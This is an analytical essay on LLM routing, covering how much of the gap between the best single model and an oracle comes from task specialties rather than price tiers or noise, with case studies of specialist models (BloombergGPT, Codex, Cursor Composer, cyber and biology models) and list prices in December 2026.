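Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, measured these parts for a recent pool of fourteen general models from seven companies. The questions covered seven task types: multiple-choice knowledge, school arithmetic, following detailed instructions, extracting data from documents, calling software tools, recognizing when no tool fits, and competitive programming. Each type had 14 questions, each asked in Korean, English and Hindi, for a total of 294.

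Lee ran the whole experiment twice with the models' randomness setting at zero, but 221 of the 4,116 scores (5.37%) still changed between runs. The main results therefore count a model as correct on a question only if it was right both times.

By this rule, the best single model, Claude Opus 5, answered 245 questions correctly, and 274 questions had a correct answer from at least one model. The routing gap was 29 questions. Using the best model for each task type raised the score to 266, which recovers 21 of the 29, or 72%. Choosing by language instead raised it to only 248. Choosing by task type and language together raised it to 268, leaving six questions that only a finer choice could recover. Of the eight questions left in the gap after choosing by task type alone, seven were programming problems.

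Before scoring the answers, Lee decided to consider a learned router only if the oracle's lead was at least five percentage points. The lead was almost ten points, but Lee built no router because only six questions of it, or 2% of the total, remained once task and language were fixed. Lee compares this 2% with the 5.37% of scores that changed between runs, but the comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of questions and the second is a share of individual models' scores.

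The baseline is also uncertain. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a much cheaper model, finished one question behind Claude Opus 5, and five different models came first across ten reasonable ways of scoring the results. The questions for each task type came from a single source, so the results don't show, for example, whether a model is good at programming or only at that one set of problems.

A bigger concern is that Lee chose the best model for each type using the same questions that measured the gain. Picking winners from small samples can create the appearance of specialties. Each type has 42 questions, counting all three languages. If fourteen models were all right 80% of the time on every type, with independent errors, the luckiest model on each type would get about 4.4 more questions right than expected. Picking the luckiest model for each of the seven types would add about 31 correct answers in total,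 while picking the luckiest model over all 294 questions would add only about 12. Choosing by task would therefore seem to gain 19 correct answers, although no model had any specialty.

Much of a 21-question gain could therefore disappear on new questions. The calculation isn't an estimate for Lee's pool, because real models differ in strength and tend to fail on the same questions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the illusory gain would fall to about 14 questions. Lee acknowledges the problem and explains that 14 questions for each combination of task and language were too few to set any aside.

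### Which models the lookup table chose

Lee then used the results to make a table that assigns one model to each of the 21 combinations of task and language. This table differs from the choice by task type that recovered 21 questions. Lee gave up some accuracy by choosing a cheaper model wherever the more expensive model led by only one question and that lead didn't hold up in both runs. With this table, the assigned models answer 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while Claude Opus 5 alone answers 245 for $7.69.

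None of the models in the table is a specialist. Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash have six entries each, GPT-5.6 Luna has four and Grok 4.3 has two, so cheap general models fill 18 of the 21 places. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest overall score in the pool, at 210, but it has six entries mainly because it is extremely cheap and made only one mistake on the 42 arithmetic questions. Only five of the 21 choices were the sole top scorer for their combination. In ten others, several models tied for the top score and Lee took the cheapest. In the remaining six, Lee took a cheaper model that was one question behind the top scorer.

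Most of the table therefore shows where a cheap model is good enough, which is what a buyer would need to know to choose between price tiers. The cost figures support this reading.

| Policy | Correct, out of 294 | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 for everything | 245 | $7.69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash for everything | 244 | $0.47 |
| Lee's table | 262 | $3.33 |
| A similar table with Grok 4.3 for all programming | 259 | $0.51 |

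A buyer could get nearly the whole saving without a router by switching from Claude Opus 5 to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Routing by Lee's table costs $3.33, seven times as much as using Gemini alone. Of that, $2.92 comes from one entry, which assigns programming questions in Korean to Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in the pool.

The last row is the experiment's best evidence for task specialties. There, a combination of cheap models with different strengths answers 15 more questions than Gemini 3.7 Flash and costs about four cents more. If that held on new questions, a buyer who had already settled on the cheapest tier would still gain from choosing by task. But luck could produce a gain of about that size in the imaginary pool with correlated errors.

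### Why another benchmark finds 22% instead of 72%

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. They ran one pool of 20 open models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, on 15 datasets, and a second pool of 13 larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on ten datasets. They assigned each dataset the model that did best on it, which is equivalent to Lee's choice by task type. Their scores are averages over datasets, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one.

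| Pool | Best single model | Best model per task or dataset | Oracle | Gain from choosing by task | Left within tasks | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, correct in both runs | 83.3% | 90.5% | 93.2% | 7.1 points | 2.7 points | 72% |
| Lee, first run only | 84.7% | 91.2% | 95.2% | 6.5 points | 4.1 points | 61% |
| Li and colleagues, 20 small models | 68.0% | 73.1% | 91.6% | 5.1 points | 18.5 points | 22% |
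| Li and colleagues, 13 larger models | 66.0% | 69.2% | 85.7% | 3.2 points | 16.5 points | 16% |

Choosing a model for each task gains a fairly similar amount in the two studies, 3 to 7 points. The further gain an oracle could make by choosing within tasks varies much more, and it accounts for most of the difference between 72% and 22%.

Lee's rule against noise explains some of the difference. When Lee counts only the first run, the oracle gets credit for more lucky answers, and the share recovered by choosing by task falls from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues use one response from each model to each question, so their oracle gets credit for every lucky answer. But the rule can't explain most of the difference, since 61% is still nearly three times 22%.

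The pools and the questions probably matter more. Many of the datasets in *LLMRouterBench* are multiple choice, and with a pool of 20 models an oracle can score well on these even if every model guesses. On a question with four options, at least one of 20 independent guesses will be right 99.7% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the best small model scored 59% and the oracle 97%. The other small models are unlikely to have had the scientific knowledge that the best one lacked. Only one of Lee's seven task types is multiple choice. The others require a number, a program or a correctly formatted answer, which is much harder to get right by luck.

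The share also depends on how finely a researcher divides the work into tasks. If every question were its own task type, choosing by task would recover the entire gap by definition. Lee's types are few but very different from one another, and each is fairly uniform. Several of Li and colleagues' datasets are broad. MMLU-Pro, for example, covers subjects from law to physics, so any difference between a model's performance in law and in physics counts as variation within a task. But most of their datasets have hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck affects their choice of the best model for each dataset less than it affects Lee's choice for each type.

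For these reasons, neither 72% nor 22% is a good general estimate of how much of the routing gap comes from task specialties. The gain in points is more informative, and Li and colleagues' figure of 3 to 5 points is probably more reliable than Lee's 7.

### What trained routers learn

The oracle and the best model per dataset both rely on hindsight. A real router has to predict from the question alone which model will succeed. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods, including classifiers, rankings, clustering and a simple lookup of the most similar past questions, on five collections of questions. With price ignored, the top five methods on each collection differed by an average of only 0.22 points, and the simple lookup did about as well as any other method. The oracle beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points and the best version of any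 router by 10.6 to 29.4 points.

Lu and colleagues argue that the routers mostly learn how strong each model is on average. They define hard questions as those that only a few models in the pool answer correctly. Many different models got these questions right, but the routers kept choosing the model with the best overall record, about as often as they did on other questions. Hard questions made up 9 to 43% of each collection but accounted for 53 to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

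Lu and colleagues expanded one collection from 23,000 training questions to 302,000, used a larger model to read the questions, and trained that model specifically for routing. These changes raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points across eight routers, leaving them about 13 points behind the oracle.

A router that has learned only each model's average strength is ranking the models on a single scale. That supports the price-tier reading, but less than it may seem to, because the test questions gave task specialties little chance to matter. In Lu and colleagues' collection, two-thirds of the test questions are reading comprehension or general question answering, and only 16 of 5,000 involve programming. A company with equal amounts of programming, tool use and document work might gain more from choosing by task.

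Lu and colleagues also checked whether noise explains the oracle's lead. They had each of nine models answer the same 5,000 questions ten times, and counted a model as correct on a question only if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so the differences between the models in this pool mostly persist when they answer again.

However, a difference between models can persist without being a task specialty. A model that can't work out an answer may still choose the same option every time, and occasionally that option will be right. Repeating the question would not expose this as luck, and a router could not predict it from the question.

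Shihab and colleagues' results suggest that many persistent differences are of this kind. They tested eight small open models on four benchmarks, three of them multiple choice. On those three, they took each model's preferred option without random sampling, so a repeat should give nearly the same answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best model scored 60.7% and the oracle 91.3%. The best router beat the best model by only 2.3 points. Across the four benchmarks, the routers recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap between the best model and the oracle. After allowing for having tried several routers, they could not rule out that the true gain was zero.

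### Telling specialization from luck

If some models are better at some tasks, their successes should cluster in ways that chance would not produce. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, tested for this using only stored answers. They began with five copies of a small model that reads both text and images, all trained on the same 400 geometry problems. The copies differed only in the random seed used in training, so the pool should contain no specialists.

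Each copy answered each of 240 new problems 16 times. Cakiroglu and colleagues counted a problem as covered if a copy got it right at least 10% of the time. An oracle that chose the best copy for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy, which looks like a worthwhile gain.

They then shuffled all 80 answers to each problem among the five copies. This removes any real difference between the copies but keeps the difficulty of each problem. The shuffled data still produced an average gap of 9.6 points, so chance could account for most of the 11.3. In another check, they used half of the answers to choose the best copy for each problem and scored that copy on the other half. The gap shrank to 2 points.

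The test can also find specialists when they exist. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained one copy on geometry and another on MathVista, a broader set of mathematics problems with images. After light training the geometry copy was better on both subjects, so the pair formed a small ladder. After longer training each copy was better at its own subject:

| Trained on | Geometry problems answered correctly | MathVista problems answered correctly |
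|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 45.2% | 64.4% |
| MathVista | 38.8% | 67.8% |

These are task specialties in the strict sense, because the ranking reverses between subjects and both copies cost the same to run. But a router gains little from them. Over the 424 problems in the two test sets, the geometry copy alone would average 53.5%, and sending each problem to the matching copy would average 55.0%. The gain is only 1.5 points because much of what each copy learned also improved its results on the other subject.

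The two studies of noise are compatible. Cakiroglu and colleagues' first pool contained copies of one model, where chance is almost the only source of differences, while Lu and colleagues' pool contained nine different models. The shuffling test also can't show that a pool has no specialties at all, because with 16 answers per problem it missed a real gap of about 5 points half the time.

Noise makes routers harder to train as well as to evaluate. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) studies the related problem of choosing which representation of a web page to give an agent that uses websites. A router can learn only from tasks where this choice changes the outcome, but the results of those tasks also tended to flip when the same agent tried again. The agents succeeded on only 2 to 36% of tasks, and according to the paper, routing should become easier to learn as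 they improve.

### Task against difficulty at the same cost

Li and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between choosing by task and choosing by difficulty. Three of the routers they tested choose between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, an open model that cost about a nineteenth as much to run on their questions. HybridLLM predicts how hard a question is, FrugalGPT, a cascade, tries Qwen first, and RouteLLM estimates the chance that GPT-5 would do better. A fourth router, Avengers-Pro, chooses among all 13 models by their prices and records in 64 clusters of similar questions.

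| Router | Basis of choice | Average accuracy | Cost of the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HybridLLM | Predicted difficulty | 57.6% | $19 |
| Avengers-Pro, low-cost setting | Similar questions | 60.4% | $14 |
| FrugalGPT | Quality of the cheap answer | 59.7% | $59 |
| Avengers-Pro, middle setting | Similar questions | 63.1% | $56 |
| RouteLLM | Chance that GPT-5 wins | 67.7% | $111 |
| Avengers-Pro, high setting | Similar questions | 67.9% | $104 |
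| GPT-5 for everything | None | 66.0% | $126 |

At every level of spending, choosing models by question similarity did at least as well as choosing them by difficulty. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Avengers-Pro could choose from 13 models and the others from only two. A difficulty router with more models to choose from might have narrowed the gap.

RouteLLM shows more clearly where gains in accuracy come from. It was designed around price tiers, with GPT-5 as the strong model and a Qwen model as the weak one, but in effect it gained from two task specialties. It scored higher than GPT-5 alone, and nearly all of this gain came from two datasets, one of short factual questions and one of open-ended instructions, on which the Qwen model did better than GPT-5. On the other eight datasets, RouteLLM's accuracy was almost identical to GPT-5's.

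Commercial routers aren't necessarily better. Li and colleagues also tested the automatic router from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models. The router scored about a quarter lower than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was among the models it could choose. It also cost $82, more than some settings of Avengers-Pro that scored far higher, though OpenRouter may have been aiming for a low price.

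*VidRouteBench* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side, from routing requests for generated video. Its pool includes different systems as well as cheaper and more expensive settings, and the differences between these options were partly predictable. When the researchers picked the best option for each request using one random seed and scored it with another, 47% of the apparent gain remained. They found almost no predictable specialization when they applied the same analysis to the scores of twelve closed models (models whose developers keep the weights private) on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers.

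Their explanation is that the text of a request is a good indication of whether a cheap setting will produce a good result, and a router for the video pool could use this. The twelve closed models had only one setting each, so a router had no cheaper setting to choose. If that is right, it is easier to tell from a request how much quality it needs than which company's model suits it. But RewardBench covers only one kind of work, and twelve models could be equally suited to every part of it and still differ on programming or law.

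### What remains when price is ignored

When price was ignored, routing brought a small but real gain in both of Li and colleagues' model pools, on questions the routers had not trained on. Avengers-Pro raised accuracy from 66.0% to 68.6% in the pool of larger models. A version of the same method raised it from 68.0% to 71.9% in the pool of small models, which has almost no price tiers because the models are all about the same size.

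The gain depends heavily on the pool of models. RouterBench, one of the collections Lu and colleagues used, has eleven older models. Two routers of different designs scored 80.27% on it with several methods of reading the questions, which suggests they were sending everything to one model. The best router averaged 80.39%, so choosing among the eleven added almost nothing. EmbedLLM, another of the collections, has 112 open models, and the best routers there beat the best single model by roughly 6 or 7 points.

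Among the larger models in *LLMRouterBench*, GPT-5 was the best choice on seven of the ten datasets. The whole 3.2-point gain from choosing by dataset came from the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 6 points on short factual questions and by 7 on open-ended instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by 19 points on SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software and accounted for more than half of the gain. But GPT-5 easily beat Claude on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, so sending all programming tasks to Claude would have lost more points there than it gained on SWE-Bench.

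Much of the small pool's gain from choosing by dataset comes from one specialist model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which is tuned for programming. It beat Qwen3-8B, the best single model, by 21 and 15 points on two sets of short programming problems, and these two sets produced about three-fifths of the gain. On the harder LiveCodeBench, however, Qwen3-8B scored 68% and Qwen2.5-Coder only 28%. A general model would not be expected to do better on hard programming problems than on some easy ones, so Qwen3-8B may have lost points on the easy sets because of how it formatted its answers. Fin-R1, a model tuned for finance, also tied with Qwen2.5-Coder for first place on one of the easy sets.

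A router that chose the highest-scoring model for each subject would not have picked the finance or medical model, even for its own subject. Fin-R1 scored 69% on questions about financial reports, while Qwen3-8B scored 74%. UltraMedical, built from the general model Llama 3.1, scored 68.5% on medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 scored 68.3%, and a newer general model of the same size scored 81.6%.

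## Whether specialist models keep their lead over general ones

UltraMedical's results suggest comparing a specialist model both with general models that cost about the same to run and with general models released later. An early case from finance shows that the two comparisons can give very different results.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues trained it from scratch on 51% financial text and 49% general text (*BloombergGPT*, 2023). The financial text was mostly web pages, along with news, company filings and press releases. They wrote that results from earlier specialist models showed that general models "cannot replace them". *FinGPT* (2023) puts the training cost at $2.67 million and warns that such a model can quickly become outdated as markets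 change, so its owner may have to pay to train it again.

OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT, using Bloomberg's published scores because outsiders had no access to the model. Its tables also include small models, each tuned for one task, and OPT-66B, an older general model that is the closest of those tested to BloombergGPT in size. The last row below gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed items and false ones.

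| Task | BloombergGPT | OPT-66B | GPT-4 | Small model tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of sentences in financial news | 51 | 49 | 86 | 84 |
| Tone toward a particular company or topic | 75 | 52 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 79 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 57 | 83 |
| Calculations from financial reports, in conversation | 43 | 28 | 76 | 61 |

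BloombergGPT beat the general model of similar size on all five tasks, so the financial training probably helped. But GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five, and by 33 points on the calculations. The two models came out within weeks of each other, so BloombergGPT's lead was brief. Li, Chan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 won because it was larger. If so, GPT-4 also cost more to run, and its win doesn't show that a general model was better at equal cost. Qwen3-8B's later win over Fin-R1, a finance model of about the same size, is better evidence on that point.

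The small tuned models held up better than BloombergGPT. They stayed ahead of GPT-4 on headlines and names, and beat it 56 to 47 at identifying how two entities in a company filing are related. These tasks call for labels from a fixed scheme, which a model can learn from examples without knowing much about finance. The specialization was also very narrow. The program that scored 83 at finding names, which used an older statistical method and no language model, scored only 17 when trained on ordinary text instead of financial agreements.

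### OpenAI's coding models

OpenAI has twice built separate models for code and then folded the work back into its general models. The first was the original Codex, from 2021. According to *From Codex to GPT-5.4* (Vaughan, 2026), GPT-4 was good enough at code to make it obsolete, and OpenAI stopped building separate code models.

OpenAI returned to separate coding models in 2025. That September it released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further on engineering work such as building projects, fixing bugs and reviewing code. OpenAI's *Lançamento de upgrades do Codex* (2025) recommends the model only for coding agents and gives it the same price per token (a word or part of a word) as GPT-5. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5-Codex was better at matching its effort to the task. On the 10% of OpenAI employees' requests that needed the least output, it produced 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5,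 which made it much cheaper for simple requests. On the 10% that needed the most, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing.

Five more Codex models followed in about five months, and their training sometimes extended beyond software. OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an updated general reasoning model whose training also included mathematics and research, according to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).

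GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early 2026, was the last of the line. In March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, a general model that it said incorporated the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said this was partly to simplify the choice between models for people using Codex, its coding tool. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, and the price of GPT-5.3-Codex comes from Vaughan's *The Codex CLI Model Landscape in May 2026*.

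| Test | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 47.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 65.8% | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| Investment-banking spreadsheets (internal test) | 68.4% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
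| Financial analysis (FinanceAgent v1.1) | 59.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $1.75 / $14 | $1.75 / $14 | $2.50 / $15 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex cost the same, which makes them a good test of specialization. The coding model was 15 points better at command-line work but only about one point better at software engineering. It was also well ahead on web searches, spreadsheets and operating a computer, none of which is coding in the usual sense. Part of its lead in operating a computer came from a new setting that kept screenshots at full resolution; OpenAI had reported a score of 64.7% without it. It did worse than GPT-5.2 on only one test in the table, financial analysis. GPT-5.3-Codex therefore looks more like a newer and generally better model than a coding specialist. Perhaps learning to work through long coding tasks also helped it with other long tasks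 on a computer, but it may simply have had a better base model.

GPT-5.4 then overtook the coding model on every test in the table except command-line work, where it trailed by two points. It also cost 43% more for input and 7% more for output. A customer who only needed command-line work could therefore get slightly better results for less money by staying with the specialist, and in May Vaughan still recommended the specialist for large volumes of such work. OpenAI did not continue the line despite this small lead on one kind of coding.

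All the Codex models listed in OpenAI's *All models* have shut down or are about to. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5.3-Codex on April 1, 2027, and it recommends GPT-6 Sol, a general model, as the replacement. The current version, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens according to Zapier, so the price has stayed in roughly the same range. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Sol as its usual choice for everyday work, including coding.

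OpenAI also promises less notice before it retires specialized variants, at least three months compared with six for general models. It closed fine-tuning on its self-serve platform to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI shuts down the underlying models. A company that wants a specialist model that lasts therefore has good reason to start from an open model, as Cursor did.

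### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and presented it as a model only for code. Co-founder Aman Sanger said it "can't do your taxes or write poetry", according to AI Scroll's *Cursor Unveils Composer 2*. On CursorBench, the company's own test, it scored 61.3, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 but behind GPT-5.4 at 63.9. It cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, one fifth of GPT-5.4's input price and one sixth of its output price.

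Composer 2 did less well on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test that Cursor hadn't designed, scoring 61.7% against the 75.1% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. The companies may have run the test with different software around their models, which can change the scores. Composer 2 also had an advantage on CursorBench because, as VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* points out, Cursor had tuned the model for its own agent.

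Composer 2.5 followed in May, with further training on the same open base, Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it rivaled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding for a fraction of their prices. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company, calculates that it cost a tenth as much as Opus 4.7. If these results hold outside Cursor's product, Composer 2.5 is the strongest of the language specialists here, since few buyers would pay ten times as much for about the same coding ability.

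But it isn't clear how much of this advantage came from specialization. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are expensive general models, and a fair test would use a cheap one, ideally Kimi K2.5 itself. Kimi K2.5 has just over a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so it was already inexpensive to run for its size, and Composer 2.5 should cost about the same. Comparing the two models would show how much Cursor's training improved coding and how much it worsened performance on other work.

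List prices are also a rough guide to running costs. In February, Cursor charged seven times as much for Composer 1.5 as it did for Composer 2 a month later. It had a commercial reason to keep the new price low. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* explains that Cursor depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both companies, which offered cheap flat-rate plans.

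General models have since reached Composer's price range. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, a fifth of Composer 2.5's price, and GPT-6.1 Terra costs twice as much as Composer 2.5. If either model worked as well as Composer in Cursor's agent, the case for a separate coding model would be much weaker.

Cursor has moved toward Grok, the model family of its new owner's AI business. In July, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). In August, Cursor called Grok 4.6 an early look at what the two could build together, though Cursor's website still listed Composer beside Grok. On November 30, the Cursor product became Grok Build. It kept its agent harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*,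 credits the harness for Cursor's popularity. The harness is specialized for coding and can stay in use after any particular model is replaced.

### Security and biology: skill or permission

OpenAI dropped its coding variants but has kept releasing models for cybersecurity. It released a preview based on GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026 and, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. That day, OpenAI also announced that it would retire the preview and told the preview's users to move to the most capable cyber model they could access.

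Some of these products differ from general models mainly in what OpenAI permits. In August it set up two levels of access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends Blue for most defensive work and says it provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. So Blue was just another name for a general model with different safeguards, though OpenAI listed it separately in its model catalog. Red was the name for what OpenAI calls advanced cybersecurity models, meant for authorized vulnerability research. These may well be more capable, but OpenAI's catalog describes them by purpose and gives no scores against the general models. OpenAI has since deprecated both names.

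This line could have survived solely because its models are allowed to do work that the public ones refuse. APIYI, which resells access to models, reports that OpenAI rated the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra "Critical", and that the public version refuses to look for vulnerabilities or write code to exploit them. Legitimate defenders need a version that will do this work, and OpenAI would have to offer them one even if it had the same weights as the public model.

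OpenAI lists a separate line of models for life sciences research and restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, but its catalog has no figures showing whether these models are better at biology than GPT-6 Astra. Until someone compares them on the same tasks, they are evidence that OpenAI sells bounded services, but only weak evidence that it needs specialist models to do so.

### Hurricanes

Some specialist models outside language are doing much better. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which *Nature* published in August 2026, predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, through September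 6, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. It predicted the storms' strength about as well as the center did.

These comparisons include other forecasting models and human forecasters, but no general language models. They show that a specialist leads its field, but not how far ahead of GPT-6 or Claude it is. It is hard to imagine a fair contest in which a language model reads the state of the atmosphere as text. A general model would more likely write a forecasting program or call an existing one, and the specialized calculation would still happen outside the language model.

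### How the structure of data protects specialists

Rezaee (2026) makes a general argument of this kind in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers that covers nine kinds of data, including tables, networks, time series, molecules and protein structures. Specialized designs for such data have assumptions built in. For example, a road network is the same whatever order its roads are listed in, and a model designed for networks can guarantee that the order doesn't affect its answer. A language model reads the list from beginning to end and has to learn that the order is irrelevant. In one study that Rezaee cites, researchers changed only how they put a network into words, and the language model's accuracy changed by between 5 and 62 percentage points, depending on the task.

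In the review's most direct test, Tan and colleagues removed or replaced the language model in each of three well-known forecasting systems. Across thirteen datasets, the simpler versions did better in most comparisons and took as little as a thousandth of the time to train and run. Shuffling the input barely changed the original systems' predictions, although order matters in a time series. The language models evidently added little to these three systems, but Rezaee leaves open whether the result extends to others.

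Language models do better when people can write the important structure as symbols without losing much. Text-only models given a maze as text did better than models given the same maze as a picture. This approach has partly worked for molecules, which chemists can write as strings of characters. MoLFormer, a model trained on 1.1 billion such strings, beat models designed for networks of atoms on several tests. Smaller models of the same kind as MoLFormer missed rings and branches until researchers gave them the network as well. MoLFormer is a specialist trained on chemistry, so its success shows that a text-like format can work but is little evidence about general models.

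Rezaee calls this property "discretizability" and treats it as a main influence on where specialists survive. It helps explain the contrast between BloombergGPT and the hurricane model. Financial news and computer code are already text, so a model specialized in them can have the same basic design as a general model and differ only in its training. The developer of the next general model can add similar training. The text of a program shows only indirectly what the program does when it runs, but a model can get that information by running the program, as GPT-5-Codex does when it reviews code. A weather model's advantage comes partly from how it represents the atmosphere, and training a general model on more text would not reproduce that.

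The argument is about designs more than domains, so it doesn't predict that every financial or medical specialist model will lose. A hospital's own records might contain information that no general model has been trained on. The evidence is also uneven, with one paper on code, two on protein structure and 21 on networks. Only 29 of the 186 papers date from 2026, so many of the language models tested are well behind current ones.

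### Proteins

Protein design usually falls to specialized biology models, but on November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), which summarizes a report by *Nature*.

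Specialized models still helped to supply the protein sequences and choose which candidates to test. The 11% is therefore the result of a general model and specialists working together, and measuring GPT-6.2's contribution would require a comparison with the specialists alone on the same five targets. Rezaee distinguishes between replacing a specialized model and directing one, and finds that language models are increasingly good at directing. OpenAI's experiment seems to involve both, because GPT-6.2 produced its own designs and also drew on other models.

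Specialization can also move inside a system that looks more general. Rezaee's example is SaProt, a model that processes proteins much as a language model processes sentences. The sequence of a protein's building blocks proved insufficient, so SaProt's developers used another program to convert the protein's three-dimensional shape into extra symbols, which they added to the model's vocabulary. Rezaee concludes that such systems have "relocated" specialization without eliminating it. Counting only the models with specialized designs would miss this kind of specialization.

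### The missing measurement

General models keep improving at specialized work, but this doesn't tell us whether they are catching up, because specialist models improve too. Rezaee proposes measuring the gap directly. If *L* is a model's error and *N* its size or the amount of its training data, the gap is

Δ(*N*) = *L*(general, *N*) − *L*(specialist, *N*).

Suppose that with each doubling in size the general model's error falls from 10 to 8 to 6, while the specialist's falls from 7 to 5 to 3. The general model improves every time, but the gap stays at 3. Rezaee searched for studies that had scaled up a language model alongside a matched specialist and tracked the gap between them, and found none. The closest was a study by Brehmer and colleagues, which didn't use language models. It compared models of moving solid objects with and without the symmetries of space built in.

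Rezaee first wants an experiment that holds size constant and varies the complexity of the structure. Researchers would invent problems whose rules they know exactly, and give every model the same information and the same number of examples. One model would have the structure built into its design, while the general model would get it from written instructions or worked examples. If specialists survive because of structure, the performance gap between the two models should widen as the problems become more complicated. A constant gap would count against that explanation.

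For a buyer to treat the two models as equal, they would also have to cost the same to run. Tan and colleagues compared forecasting systems with and without their language models, and found that the versions with them were up to a thousand times slower and no more accurate. If running costs differed by that much, buyers would still have many uses for the specialist even if a general model matched its accuracy.

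## What prices and buyers' choices say about commoditization

Petrol and cars are both sold in price tiers, but only petrol is commoditized, because buyers treat rival sellers' petrol as interchangeable and choose by price. Most drivers will buy regular or premium petrol from whichever station is cheaper. Few people would let a small discount decide between two rival cars of the same class.

So even if general models have become price tiers, they may not be commodities. Rival models at the same price could differ by task, which would be evidence of task specialties. They could also differ in ways that affect every task, such as speed, tone or how much customers trust the seller. Fradkin explains that competition will push prices down to the cost of running the models if they are undifferentiated, but that a company can charge more if customers prefer different models at the same price, even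 when a rival's model is the most capable.

### List prices in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge one price per million tokens for the text a customer sends (input) and a higher one for the text the model writes (output).

| Input / output price | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | |
| $4 / $20 | | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon |
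| $3 / $15 | | | Gemini 4 Neon |
| $2 / $10 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | |
| $1.50 / $7.50 | | | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| $1 / $5 | GPT-6.1 Terra | | |
| $0.75 / $3.75 | | | Gemini 3.8 Flash (until December 31) |
| $0.25 / $1.50 | | | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | |

OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 80 times as much for their top model as for their cheapest. Google's top model costs about 16 times as much as its cheapest for input, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

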